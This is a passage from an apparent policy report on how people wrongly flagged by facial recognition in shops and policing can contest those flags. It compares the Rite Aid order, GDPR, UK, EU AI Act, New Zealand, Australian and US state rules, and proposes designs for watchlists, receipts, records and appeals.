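Campaigns to end an entire use of a technology have had mixed results. Germany's constitutional court struck down provisions behind a police data system in Hesse. São Paulo's metro kept its facial recognition during a legal challenge that is now on appeal, and the authorities argued that removing it would cost more. Pi and colleagues found that campaigns struggled when the harm had not yet happened and the demand threatened an institution's core interests. Individual complaints can provide the evidence of concrete harm that such campaigns lack, so the two approaches help each other.

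Banning a use of automated flags makes sense if no fact about the flagged person could change the outcome. Madison Square Garden's exclusion of lawyers came close to this, because it applied whether or not they had worked on a case against the company. An appeal is more useful when the outcome depends on the facts, such as whether a customer paid for the tablets in her bag.

### Whether disclosure helps criminals

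A suspect who learns that he is on a list may change his appearance, flee or go after the person who reported him. Citron accepted part of this argument against notice. She thought national security might outweigh a traveller's right to advance notice about the No Fly List, and the government might have to keep the program's code secret. But she suggested giving independent advisers test data that included false matches, so that outsiders could help correct the system without the government publishing the list.

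The argument for secrecy is much weaker for shops. They put up posters about the cameras, and Sainsbury's counts it as a success when identified offenders stay away. Telling a thief that he is on the list helps keep him away. The case for withholding the accuser's name is stronger, since a cashier may reasonably fear a violent customer.

Police have a stronger case for secrecy before a stop than after it. Once officers have held a man for half an hour, refusing to tell him that a camera flagged him protects little, although the reason he is on the watchlist may still be sensitive.

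Operators also have ordinary reasons to prefer secrecy. Idaho and a supplier of teacher assessments in Houston used trade secrecy to obstruct scrutiny. New York police denied any institutional relationship with the face-search company Clearview AI, and reporters later contradicted them. A regulator or judge should therefore see the material before accepting that disclosing it would do harm.

### Facts and values

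Better records would settle some of these disagreements. Shops' logs could show how many wrongful ejections come from false matches, bad watchlist entries or confused staff, and so whether money is better spent on software or reviews. A retailer could find out how many people would use an appeal by giving a card with a reference number to everyone it turns away in some branches, then comparing complaints there with those elsewhere. Counting repeat alerts would show whether corrections last. If theft rose in the branches that explained their flags, the argument for secrecy would be stronger.

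*Mathews* lets a small number of people bear errors if preventing them would burden everyone else too much. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) takes the opposite view, that vulnerable people should not have to give up basic rights even if some calculation shows they would be better off. People also disagree about how much an owner's freedom to choose customers should count against a customer's wish for an explanation.

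Suppose a complaints desk corrected one watchlist entry in 100, and spending the same money on software would prevent ten times as many errors. Someone who cares only about the number of errors would close the desk, while someone who thinks an accuser owes the accused an answer would keep it open. More data would not show that either was wrong.

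## What regulators require operators to provide

The fullest list of rights for people flagged by a shop's cameras is in an American order against a pharmacy chain that has since closed. Elsewhere, a flagged person relies mostly on general data protection law, and more specific rules are arriving slowly. The easiest way to compare the regimes is by whether they give her notice that she is on a watchlist, the reason when staff act against her, a proper human check, an answer by a set date and an appeal to somebody independent. If the operator accepts that it was wrong, the correction should also reach everyone who received the false information.

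### The Rite Aid order

Rite Aid ran facial recognition in hundreds of American stores between 2012 and 2020, did not tell customers and discouraged staff from mentioning it. The system produced thousands of false matches, according to the FTC, and staff acting on them searched customers, ordered them out or accused them in front of their families. Some customers had to leave without their medicines.

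The FTC alleges that Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible" in its list, and that most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". Employees who got such an alert were supposed to ask the person to leave and to call the police if the person refused. The first vendor had disclaimed responsibility for misidentification, and Rite Aid never asked it whether anybody had tested the software. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores.

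Rite Aid settled with the FTC in December 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's March 2024 order, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, bans the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. It also sets conditions for any other biometric security system, and for facial recognition after the ban.

Rite Aid would have to give written notice in two situations. When it adds someone to a watchlist, it must notify them before or promptly after doing so. This notice must explain the reason, describe any incident behind it, and say how long the entry will last and how to get a copy of the picture. When staff take a potentially harmful action against someone because of an alert, they must give that person a notice stating the date, approximate time and place of the alert, what staff did and how that relates to the alert. Staff must hand it over before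 they act or, if that isn't feasible, as they act. The company may omit a notice only if safety concerns or the nature of the incident prevent it from giving one.

Both notices must include an email address, an online form, a postal address and a phone number for complaints. The company must acknowledge a complaint in writing within seven days and answer it within 30 days of the acknowledgement. In its answer, the company must state whether the alert was wrong and give the basis for its decision.

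These duties work best for false matches. The company must also review its watchlist every month and remove any picture linked to two or more false alerts. Under that rule, the Bronx picture could have been removed within weeks if staff recorded the errors.

The order gives less protection to customers whom staff wrongly approach. The company has to investigate whether staff responded properly, but in its letter it need only state whether the alert was accurate and describe in general terms what it has done. A customer in Monia Indge's position could get a reply confirming that the alert was accurate. Someone wrongly entered in the system is better protected, because she learns of the accusation at the start, while the footage probably still exists. But the company decides whether the accusation had a reasonable basis, and the order gives her no independent appeal.

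The order also does not require Rite Aid to pass later corrections on to others who received an entry. It did require the company to tell third parties to delete the old pictures, but this did not cover government bodies, so the police could keep whatever Rite Aid had sent them.

Notifying people on enrolment is also difficult because shops often can't name those they list. A company might argue that the "nature of a security incident" exception covers these cases. If a regulator disagreed, the company could list only people it could reach, which would rule out a large share of the entries that retailers want most.

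Nobody has had to settle that question, because Rite Aid went bankrupt twice and closed its last 89 stores in autumn 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The ban would have run until March 2029, so the notices and the complaints procedure were never used for facial recognition.

The FTC's order binds only Rite Aid and its successors. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, called it a "baseline" for industry, according to The Record. The rule against unfair business practices behind the order applies to almost every American retailer, so a complainant can reasonably cite the order as an example of what the FTC thought a careful company would do. She can't sue under that rule, because only the FTC can enforce it.

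### When a human check does not count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

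Operators argue that a guard or an officer makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline, arguing that the details were a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision.

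The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

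A shop and its facial recognition vendor divide the work much as the lender and credit agency did in *SCHUFA*. Under that ruling, a match could be the vendor's own automated decision if guards nearly always act on it.

A Dutch case about Uber involved an accusation of dishonesty, as most shop alerts do. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it said a team of employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. The employees had not spoken to the drivers. A retailer's review has the same weakness if staff eject a customer without asking her any questions.

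A shop's count of rejected alerts is also the best evidence of whether its staff or the software makes the decisions. If staff have rejected none of the last 300 alerts, the software is in effect deciding, whereas a shop whose staff reject a quarter can show that they make some of the decisions.

The claimant must also show that the effect on her was significant enough. Under European regulators' guidance, this depends on how far a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. A single ejection from one of several supermarkets in a town may not qualify, but a year on a watchlist that every cheap supermarket in the area uses is much more likely to.

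If she clears both hurdles, she gets more than a second look. Article 22 bars automated decisions based on biometric data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. A shop that can't point to either would have to stop deciding that way. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract. That would matter little here, since nobody needs a face scan to buy milk.)

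The same court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A mathematical formula alone is not an adequate explanation, and an accuracy figure such as "99.98%" presumably isn't either.

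Article 22 doesn't cover police work. A separate EU directive sets similar limits on automated decisions by police.

### The British replacement

In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. They allow most automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the outcome.

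In Britain, the old restriction still applies to sensitive data, which includes face templates used to identify people. Without explicit consent, an organisation can't let software alone take a significant decision based on such data unless there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. So a British shopper ejected by a guard who simply followed the system's alert has roughly the same argument as a French shopper.

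The British test is worded differently. A decision counts as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. *SCHUFA* doesn't bind British courts, though they may take account of it. The British text focuses on the person who took the decision, which makes it a little harder to treat the vendor's match as a decision in its own right. Ministers can also make regulations that say what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so the government could decide, without a new Act, whether a guard's glance at a screen counts.

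Parallel rules for the police add one exception. A force can withhold the safeguards where, for example, they would obstruct an investigation, but it must then have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

These articles apply alongside the access and complaint rights that a wrongly flagged shopper already has. They are separate from the facial recognition legislation that the government announced in November 2026.

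### The EU's limits on live police searches

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than data protection law by prohibiting police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for three purposes. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third purpose is to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, which don't include shoplifting and must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

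A country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority whose decision is binding must then approve each use in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* includes an exception for emergencies in which getting approval first is impossible. The police must then apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete what they collected. They also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based only on the software's output.

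The cameras may only confirm the identity of people the police are specifically looking for. The Metropolitan Police takes watchlists of 10,000 or more names to crime hotspots, which would be hard to fit within these rules.

The EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police does not cover searches of footage recorded some time earlier. In 2025 Hungary allowed its police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Pride marches, where attending was punishable only by a fine. Such offences fall far short of the four-year threshold for live use, so whether the ban applies depends on whether the search counts as live. The Act treats searches after a short delay as live, to stop police evading the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not set a limit in hours. For later searches of footage for a particular suspect, police need authorisation in advance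 or within 48 hours, with some exceptions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

The ban doesn't apply to shops, stadiums or other private operators, but the GDPR already restricts their use of biometric data.

### What the AI Act requires for each alert

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems apply to private operators. These systems include software that identifies people at a distance, but not a passport gate that only checks a traveller against her own document. Operators must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to overrule the system, and must inform anyone it makes or helps to make decisions about.

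The rule most relevant to a false match is that nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Blue Note Logic, a compliance company that quotes the provision, notes an exemption for police, border and asylum authorities where the requirement is disproportionate under national or EU law. The word "separately" should keep the second person from seeing the first one's verdict. Otherwise the second check would help less than it seems to, because people follow a suggestion from a human about as readily as one from a machine.

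The Act also requires these systems to record which database each search used, the image that produced a match and who verified it. Operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A customer who complains after ten days could still find out whose face the software had picked out, even though Facewatch would normally have deleted the alert by then.

She has two more rights. Anyone can complain to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems, though the authority uses complaints to guide its inspections and doesn't have to rule on each case. *Article 86* also lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but sets no deadline for the answer. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes the purpose of these explanations as giving people a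 foundation for exercising their rights.

Critics consider this right too narrow. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that operators may classify their own systems as not high-risk and then owe no explanation. That looks difficult for facial recognition, since matching a face to a list of suspects is more than a minor preparatory task when a guard acts on the result. The commentary's other objection is that the right exists only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This objection is stronger here, because a customer ejected once from one shop faces the same obstacle as under Article 22.

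### Dates, and systems that escape them

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them because the technical standards and the national supervisors weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

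| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on live police identification | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Complaint to the supervising authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Two-person verification, human oversight, logs, duty to inform | 2 December 2027 |
| All high-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
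| High-risk duties for older systems in private hands | Only after a significant change in design |

The amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but it left Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on those systems, unchanged. An operator that receives a request now can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so a customer should also rely on the GDPR when she asks for an explanation.

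The last row of the table could matter more than the delay. If at least one unit of a model was lawfully on the EU market before December 2027, the vendor can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. A supermarket could then install a 2026 model in 2029 and never have to provide two-person verification. Vendors often replace their matching algorithms, which looks like a significant change, but they may well dispute that. Customers need to ask for the software's version number to look up its error rate, and they can also use it to check which rules apply.

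### New Zealand

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner examined one grocery group's facial recognition system and then wrote rules for all such systems. The group, Foodstuffs North Island, ran the system live in 25 supermarkets for about six months in 2024 while the Commissioner monitored it. The cameras scanned faces some 226 million times, often scanning the same people on repeat visits, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

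During the Foodstuffs trial, two trained employees had to verify each match, as the EU will require from December 2027. Staff turned down about 31% of the alerts, which is good evidence that they were really checking. Shops listed people only for seriously harmful behaviour, did not share their lists with each other, and left out children and people they thought vulnerable. Foodstuffs also raised the similarity threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial.

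The safeguards still failed Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman. Staff at a Rotorua supermarket mistook her for a listed thief and told her to leave, even though she offered identification. Foodstuffs blamed human error.

The Commissioner concluded in June 2025 that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. An evaluation for Foodstuffs estimated that the system cut serious harmful behaviour by 16%, a much smaller effect than Sainsbury's claims for its pilot. The New Zealand evaluation used comparison shops, so its estimate is probably the better guide to what such systems achieve.

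The Biometric Processing Privacy Code took effect in November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. They must show that the processing is effective and proportionate, adopt reasonable safeguards and tell people about the processing before or when they collect the data. The Commissioner's suggested safeguards include telling people that they are on a watchlist, telling them when staff act on a match, and explaining how to challenge either. The code lets each operator decide which safeguards are reasonable, so a customer can argue that the operator should have told her about a watchlist entry or match, but she can't point to a fixed duty to do so.

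General privacy law also gives an organisation 20 working days to answer a request for access or correction. If the organisation corrects a record, it must, as far as reasonably practicable, tell anyone it gave the information to. Complaints go to the Commissioner and then, if necessary, to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages.

### Australia

Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 and 2025 that two retailers had collected sensitive information without consent and without telling customers properly. The hardware chain Bunnings scanned customers in 63 stores between 2018 and 2021 to spot people it associated with violence or theft. The discount chain Kmart scanned customers in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to catch refund fraud.

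Bunnings appealed, and in February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the more important part of the finding against it. Australian law allows a company to collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to address serious threats or unlawful activity. The tribunal accepted that Bunnings met this test, given the violence its staff had faced. It upheld the findings that the company had given customers inadequate notice and lacked proper privacy practices. It also ruled that scanning customers' faces counted as collecting their data, even though the system deleted the faces of unlisted customers within milliseconds.

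Unlike Bunnings, Kmart was trying to prevent refund fraud, which costs money but seldom injures anybody. Staff can also check a receipt at the counter, so the reasoning that helped Bunnings may not help a retailer in Kmart's position.

Neither case gave anything to anyone who had been wrongly stopped. People in that position can ask the company for access to their data and ask it to correct the data. They can also require it to take reasonable steps to tell other organisations about the correction. They can complain to the Commissioner and, since June 2025, sue over a serious invasion of privacy.

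From 10 December 2026, Australian companies must also disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make significant decisions, or that do something substantially and directly related to making one. The second part keeps a system in scope even when a guard decides how to act on its output, which avoids the problem the court had to solve in *SCHUFA*. But the rule only requires disclosure in a policy that few shoppers will read, and doesn't require companies to notify the person whom staff are escorting out.

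### American states

Illinois gives people the strongest claim for damages over a face scan, but its statute covers consent and provides no way to dispute a flag. Minnesota's privacy law, in effect since July 2025, comes closer to providing one. When profiling contributes to a significant decision about them, Minnesotans can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. If the data were wrong, they can have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. They can also get a list of the specific third parties that received their data.

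The law's definition of a significant decision includes denying someone access to essential goods or services, which could plausibly cover a ban from a pharmacy or the only supermarket in a small town. The company must answer within 45 days, a deadline it can extend once, and must offer an internal appeal. But the law does not restrict a company's ability to prevent or respond to illegal activity, and a retailer would certainly invoke that exception. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so shoppers can't sue under it. Connecticut residents have had a similar right since July 2026.

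Other state laws leave shops out. Colorado's 2024 AI law provided for an appeal with human review of adverse decisions, but only in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The legislature postponed its start to June 2026 to allow time for revisions. From January 2027, California's new rules on automated decisions will require notice and either an opt-out or a human appeal. An early draft covered access to groceries and medicine, so it would have applied to shop bans, but the regulator removed that category before adopting the rules.

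### The regimes compared

| Regime | Notice of being listed | Reason for an action | Human check | Deadline for an answer | Independent appeal | Correction passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No individual notice | Explanation on request, for significant decisions | Two people, with exceptions for police and borders | None | Complaint to an authority that need not decide the case | Not required |
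| EU GDPR | General notice, details on request | On request | On request, if a permitted decision was automated | One month, extendable | Regulator or court | Yes, unless impossible or disproportionate |
| UK data protection law | General notice, details on request | On request | On request, if a permitted decision was automated | One month, extendable | Regulator or court | Yes, unless impossible or disproportionate |
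| Rite Aid order | In writing | In writing, when staff act | Trained staff, who record their verdict on each alert | 37 days | None | Not required |
| New Zealand | A suggested safeguard | A suggested safeguard | A suggested safeguard | 20 working days | Commissioner, then tribunal | Where reasonably practicable |
| Australia | General notice | On request | Not required | Usually 30 days | Commissioner, then tribunal | On request |
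| Minnesota | No individual notice | On request, for significant decisions | Re-evaluation if the data were wrong | 45 days, extendable | None, though the attorney general can act | Not required, but the person can get a list of recipients |

Only the order against a defunct company requires operators to notify people individually, and it offers no independent appeal. Every regime that offers one leaves flagged people to find out for themselves that they were flagged. A retailer could now use a printed card to combine the American notices with the European right to go to a regulator, which would give its customers more than any of these regimes requires.

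Enforcement has focused on whether a company may scan everyone who enters and what it must tell them, more than on how people can contest a flag. The Spanish supermarket fine and both Australian cases were about scanning and notice. The FTC's action against Rite Aid did concern people whom staff had wrongly confronted, but the settlement did not compensate them.

Regulators have also enforced the duty to explain automated decisions, though against lenders. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly why its software had rejected credit card applications. Regulators have been able to formally enforce the EU's limits on live police identification only since August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, and no case can arise under the two-person rule before December 2027.

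## Building a system whose flags can be contested

A shop can answer a complaint about an alert only if it prepared before the alert went off. Somebody has to know why the person is on the watchlist, who checked the match and what staff then did, and the shop has to still have the pictures. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which covers the New Zealand supermarkets whose trial the Privacy Commissioner examined, sets out unusually detailed rules. They are a good starting point, though they leave gaps that an operator could fill fairly cheaply.

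### Before anyone goes on the list

The contract with the vendor comes first because it is hard to change later. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) found that Amsterdam's tenders typically run for three years, and that the city can't add requirements such as more transparency until the next one. A retailer should make the vendor agree at the start to record the score, threshold and software version for every alert, to hand over these records when somebody complains, and to give notice before changing the matching algorithm.

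The operator then needs a written rule for who goes on the watchlist and on what evidence. Foodstuffs lists people for violence, abuse, damage or stealing high-value items, and for actively helping someone else do these things. Its staff need a reasonable belief "based on supporting evidence". A tighter rule would require a clip of the act itself, a signed account from whoever saw it and, for a theft, the till records for that visit. Checking the till records takes a few minutes and would probably have cleared Byron Long, who had paid for his cat treats.

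Each watchlist picture needs checking too. Rite Aid took some of its pictures from employees' phones and news stories, according to the FTC. The College of Policing tells forces to record where each image came from, use the most recent suitable one, and take all reasonable steps to confirm that it shows the right person. An operator could also test each new picture against, say, 10,000 photographs of people who have agreed to help. This test would have caught the Rite Aid picture that set off over 900 alerts in five days. If each of the 130 or so stores involved had 1,000 customers a day, the picture matched about one visitor in 700, so the test would have produced about 14 alerts before the picture was used in any store.

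Foodstuffs requires two authorised staff to confirm that a person meets the watchlist criteria and that the information is accurate. The second approver is a stronger check if they work at another branch and find the footage themselves, because a guard with a grudge could otherwise choose which clip they see. Unlike Foodstuffs, police forces can list children, but they must document whether a watchlist includes people they believe to be under 18 or under 13. One reason is that software confuses young children with one another more often than adults.

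Every watchlist entry needs an expiry date that the software enforces. Foodstuffs keeps accomplices on its list for three months and offenders for up to two years. It also lists people who return in breach of a trespass notice, if they got the notice for harmful behaviour. That is reasonable when the notice was justified, but a customer who was wrongly given one could renew her own entry just by returning to the shop. When the only new fact is that somebody came back, the operator should review the original evidence before extending the entry.

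The entry should stay in the shop that made it until somebody outside the shop has checked the footage. Foodstuffs never shares entries between shops, and gives police information from the system only when the law compels it. The drawback is that a thief can start afresh at the next branch. Local lists still appear to help, as the company's independent evaluator estimates that the system cut serious harmful behaviour by 13% and shoplifting by 23% from the start of the trial to early July 2026. A retailer that does share entries should log every recipient from the first day, so that it can send them any correction.

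### When an alert comes in

Seeing a verdict first sways people, so the reviewer's screen should initially show only the two pictures, side by side and at the same size. Once the reviewer has recorded whether the pictures show the same person, the screen can add the score and the alleged offence. If the entry carries a warning for violence, staff need to know before they approach the customer, but the reviewer doesn't need that information to compare the faces.

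A second reviewer should then compare the pictures without seeing the first one's answer. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of wrong alerts and rejects 5% of right ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of wrong alerts get past both, and the shop loses about 10% of the right ones. In practice, a lookalike who fools one reviewer will often fool the other, so the share of wrong alerts that get through is between 9% and 30%. If a small shop doesn't have two trained people on every shift, the second can work remotely, though a thief may leave while they decide.

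The operator can test its reviewers by occasionally planting a pair of pictures that it knows show different people. Airport X-ray screeners get similar tests, with images of weapons that aren't in the bag. The system has to reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers, so that nobody goes looking for the person in the picture.

To avoid approaching the wrong person, staff need a handset showing the camera picture that triggered the alert, and should check the customer's face and clothes against that picture before speaking. If a reviewer rejects the alert, the system should withdraw it from every device that received it. At Kenwood High School, the principal acted on an alert that others had already cancelled.

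Staff should approach the customer quietly, away from the queue, and without blocking the way out. They could say something like "Our cameras have picked out someone who looks like you, and I'd like to check that we haven't made a mistake", which is true and is not an accusation. Asking for identification helps only if the entry includes a name. Foodstuffs records a name only if the person volunteered it or the shop got it some other way, so many customers could show a passport without proving whether the match is correct. If staff are still unsure and nobody is in danger, they should let the customer carry on shopping.

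### The receipt

If staff act on an alert, the customer should leave with a piece of paper. It could read like this:

> At 5.15 pm on 3 May, staff at our Mill Road shop asked you to leave after a camera alert. The watchlist entry concerns an incident on 22 April. If you think we made a mistake, please contact us at the address or phone number below and quote reference MR4471. We will keep the pictures from the alert until 1 August so we can check them, or delete them sooner if you ask. Someone who had no part in this decision will answer you within 14 days.

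The date of the incident lets the flagged person look up where she was. The receipt leaves out the accusation because, after a false match, she would learn about somebody else's alleged crime. She can get the details once a reviewer has confirmed that the entry is about her.

The reference number also means that a complainant doesn't have to send a passport. Warren Rajah had to send one. The shop can use the number to find the record, and then needs only a photograph of the complainant to compare with the camera picture. If the faces differ, staff approached the wrong person.

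A customer who has threatened staff may have to get the receipt by post or go without one. In other cases, the handset can print the receipt when guards log the approach, so that they don't quietly skip it.

### The sealed record

Logging an approach should also save a file that nobody can edit afterwards.

| Contents | What a reviewer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Camera picture, with the time and camera | Whether staff approached the person who set off the alert |
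| Picture from the watchlist | Whether the two faces look alike |
| Score, threshold and number of faces searched | How close the match was to the limit, and how often to expect such errors |
| Software name and version | Which accuracy tests apply |
| Each reviewer's name, answer and time | Whether anyone checked before staff acted |
| Watchlist entry as it stood that day | What staff believed the person had done |
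| What staff did, and their notes | Whether the response was justified |
| Everyone who received the alert or the entry | Who needs to get a correction |

The file doesn't need the face templates, because the vendor can recreate them from the pictures if it keeps the old version of the software. The system can compute a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the contents. If the receipt shows part of that code, a regulator can later confirm that the shop hasn't replaced the file.

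The operator should also record who opens or deletes the file. UK police must log at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data in their automated systems, according to the ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*. A shop could log the same actions. An erasure log at least shows a complainant who deleted the evidence and when.

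### Deleting or keeping the evidence

Privacy law pushes operators to delete face data quickly, but a person who disputes an alert needs them to keep it. Foodstuffs' system deletes unmatched faces within 60 seconds and keeps pictures from an alert only until midnight that day. Head office keeps an email about each alert for three years, without the picture. If staff turn a customer away at nine in the evening, the system deletes her picture three hours later. After that, the company can confirm that there was an alert, but nobody can check the picture. Ordinary CCTV runs on a separate system and may still show her, so a reviewer could compare a still from it with the watchlist picture if both survive.

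Keeping every alert picture for months would solve this, but the operator would then hold pictures of people who merely resemble suspected thieves, including many whom staff had correctly left alone. Hackers might steal the pictures, and police or the marketing department might ask to use them. In its advice on police use, the ICO treats long storage and possible reuse of images as relevant to how far a system intrudes on people, and the right to an appeal or review as a safeguard. An operator can't keep storage to a minimum and also keep every picture an appeal might need.

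The best compromise is probably to base how long a record is kept on what happened to the person. If staff reject an alert, the system deletes the camera picture that night and keeps only a count against the watchlist entry. If they act on it, the system seals the record for about 90 days, and the customer can use her reference number to have it deleted earlier or held until her dispute ends. A guard could still avoid creating a record by not logging an approach, so a supervisor should compare a few of each day's "no match" alerts with the CCTV before the pictures are deleted. People whom staff followed but never spoke to would lose their evidence, because they wouldn't know to ask for it.

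However long the retention period, a complaint has to immediately stop deletion at both the shop and the vendor, including deletion of footage of the original incident. The footage in Jennie Sanders's case was lost.

### Deciding the dispute

To come off the list at Foodstuffs, a person emails the company, giving the shop, the date and time of the incident, what happened, and the reasons for removal. Staff at the shop can then remove the entry "in limited circumstances". They must record their reasons either way, and the company audits them. This process suits someone who was involved in the incident and thinks the shop should forgive it. Someone listed by mistake may know nothing about the incident, and the shop that listed her also decides whether to remove her. The rules set no deadline for an answer.

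A separate team at head office would be a fairer judge. It can settle a suspected false match in two working days, because someone only has to compare two pictures. A disputed entry takes longer, perhaps 14 days, because the team must find the footage and question the accuser. The system should stop acting on the entry in the meantime, unless it concerns violence. If the accuser has left and the footage is gone, the team should delete the entry, because it can no longer show that the accusation is true.

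In its answer, the team should tell the customer which of the four errors occurred, if any, and what it looked at. The team then sends any correction to everyone on the recipient log and asks each to confirm that they have made it. It should follow up with those who don't reply, and tell the customer if anyone refuses.

After a false match, the vendor also has to stop the same alert from recurring, preferably without storing the customer's face. It can raise the threshold for that one watchlist entry to just above her score, which requires no data about her except a number. The system may then miss the listed person in poor light, which is acceptable in most shoplifting cases. If the entry concerns a serious assault, it is safer to use a better picture of the attacker.

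### Lessons from Amsterdam's camera cars

Amsterdam runs a camera system whose flags people can dispute. Its camera cars read number plates and check whether each parked car has a permit or a paid session. If the driver hasn't paid within five minutes, an inspector looks at four photographs for an innocent explanation, such as unloading, and sends a colleague by scooter if unsure. Drivers have six weeks to appeal on a website that shows them the photographs, with bystanders obscured. This works partly because the city can use the number plate to identify the car's owner and write to them, whereas a shop usually has only an image of someone's face.

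Alfrink and colleagues studied how to make such systems contestable more generally. They had earlier developed a framework of five features and six working practices from a review of the academic literature. The features are built-in limits on what the software can do, controls that let people correct it, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outsiders to examine the system. The practices include involving affected people in the design, monitoring after launch and independent oversight. Nobody had tested the framework, so the researchers applied it to an invented case, a car that photographs rubbish in the street and sends out collection crews.

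A two-minute video about the system shows people feeling spied on, crews coming for objects that aren't rubbish, and the software's predictions becoming outdated. Residents then get an explanation, contact the city, talk to an official and agree with the city on what to do. In response, the city labels the camera car with its purpose, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the pictures and updates the software regularly.

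Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and asked what would get in the way. They grouped the answers into 13 obstacles.

| Area | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Taking part | People know too little about the systems; they struggle to reach the right official; their complaints don't reach developers; some groups complain much more than others; consultations attract an unrepresentative few |
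| Democratic control | The council has too little say in how software carries out policy; outside watchdogs mostly react to incidents; formal appeals are costly and stressful |
| The city's own capacity | Departments are fragmented; monitoring is weak after the pilot stage; officials don't understand the systems well enough; contracts limit control over suppliers; time and money are short |

One official described colleagues who read a score of 0.8, which measured how closely the software's outline fitted an object, as 80% accuracy. A shop guard may misread a similarity score in much the same way. Affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and get better service as a result. Confident shoppers will probably also complain more, so if an operator corrects only the entries people dispute, its list will be more accurate for them than for everyone else. When a complaint reveals a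 careless entry, the team should therefore check the others that the same employee made.

The researchers concluded that a complaint should be able to change more than the decision it disputes. People should also have a say in how the city designs a system and in the policy behind it, and developers and policymakers should each look for patterns in the complaints. For a retailer, this would mean that repeated disputes over cheap items could change the rule about who goes on the list.

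All 17 people worked for the city, ten of them in its innovation department, and they were reacting to a video they had just seen. They can describe what makes an appeals process hard to run, but not what it is like to use one. In a follow-up, *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) gave 18 practitioners an infographic based on these ideas. Over five workshops, the practitioners produced ten concept designs for more contestable public systems. This is evidence that designers can work with the ideas, but it is still unknown whether the designs would help anyone get a decision reversed.

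### How many people it takes

Amsterdam's officials pointed out that a city must predict how many requests it will get before it can hire staff to handle them. One compared the problem to freedom of information requests, where staff were two years behind.

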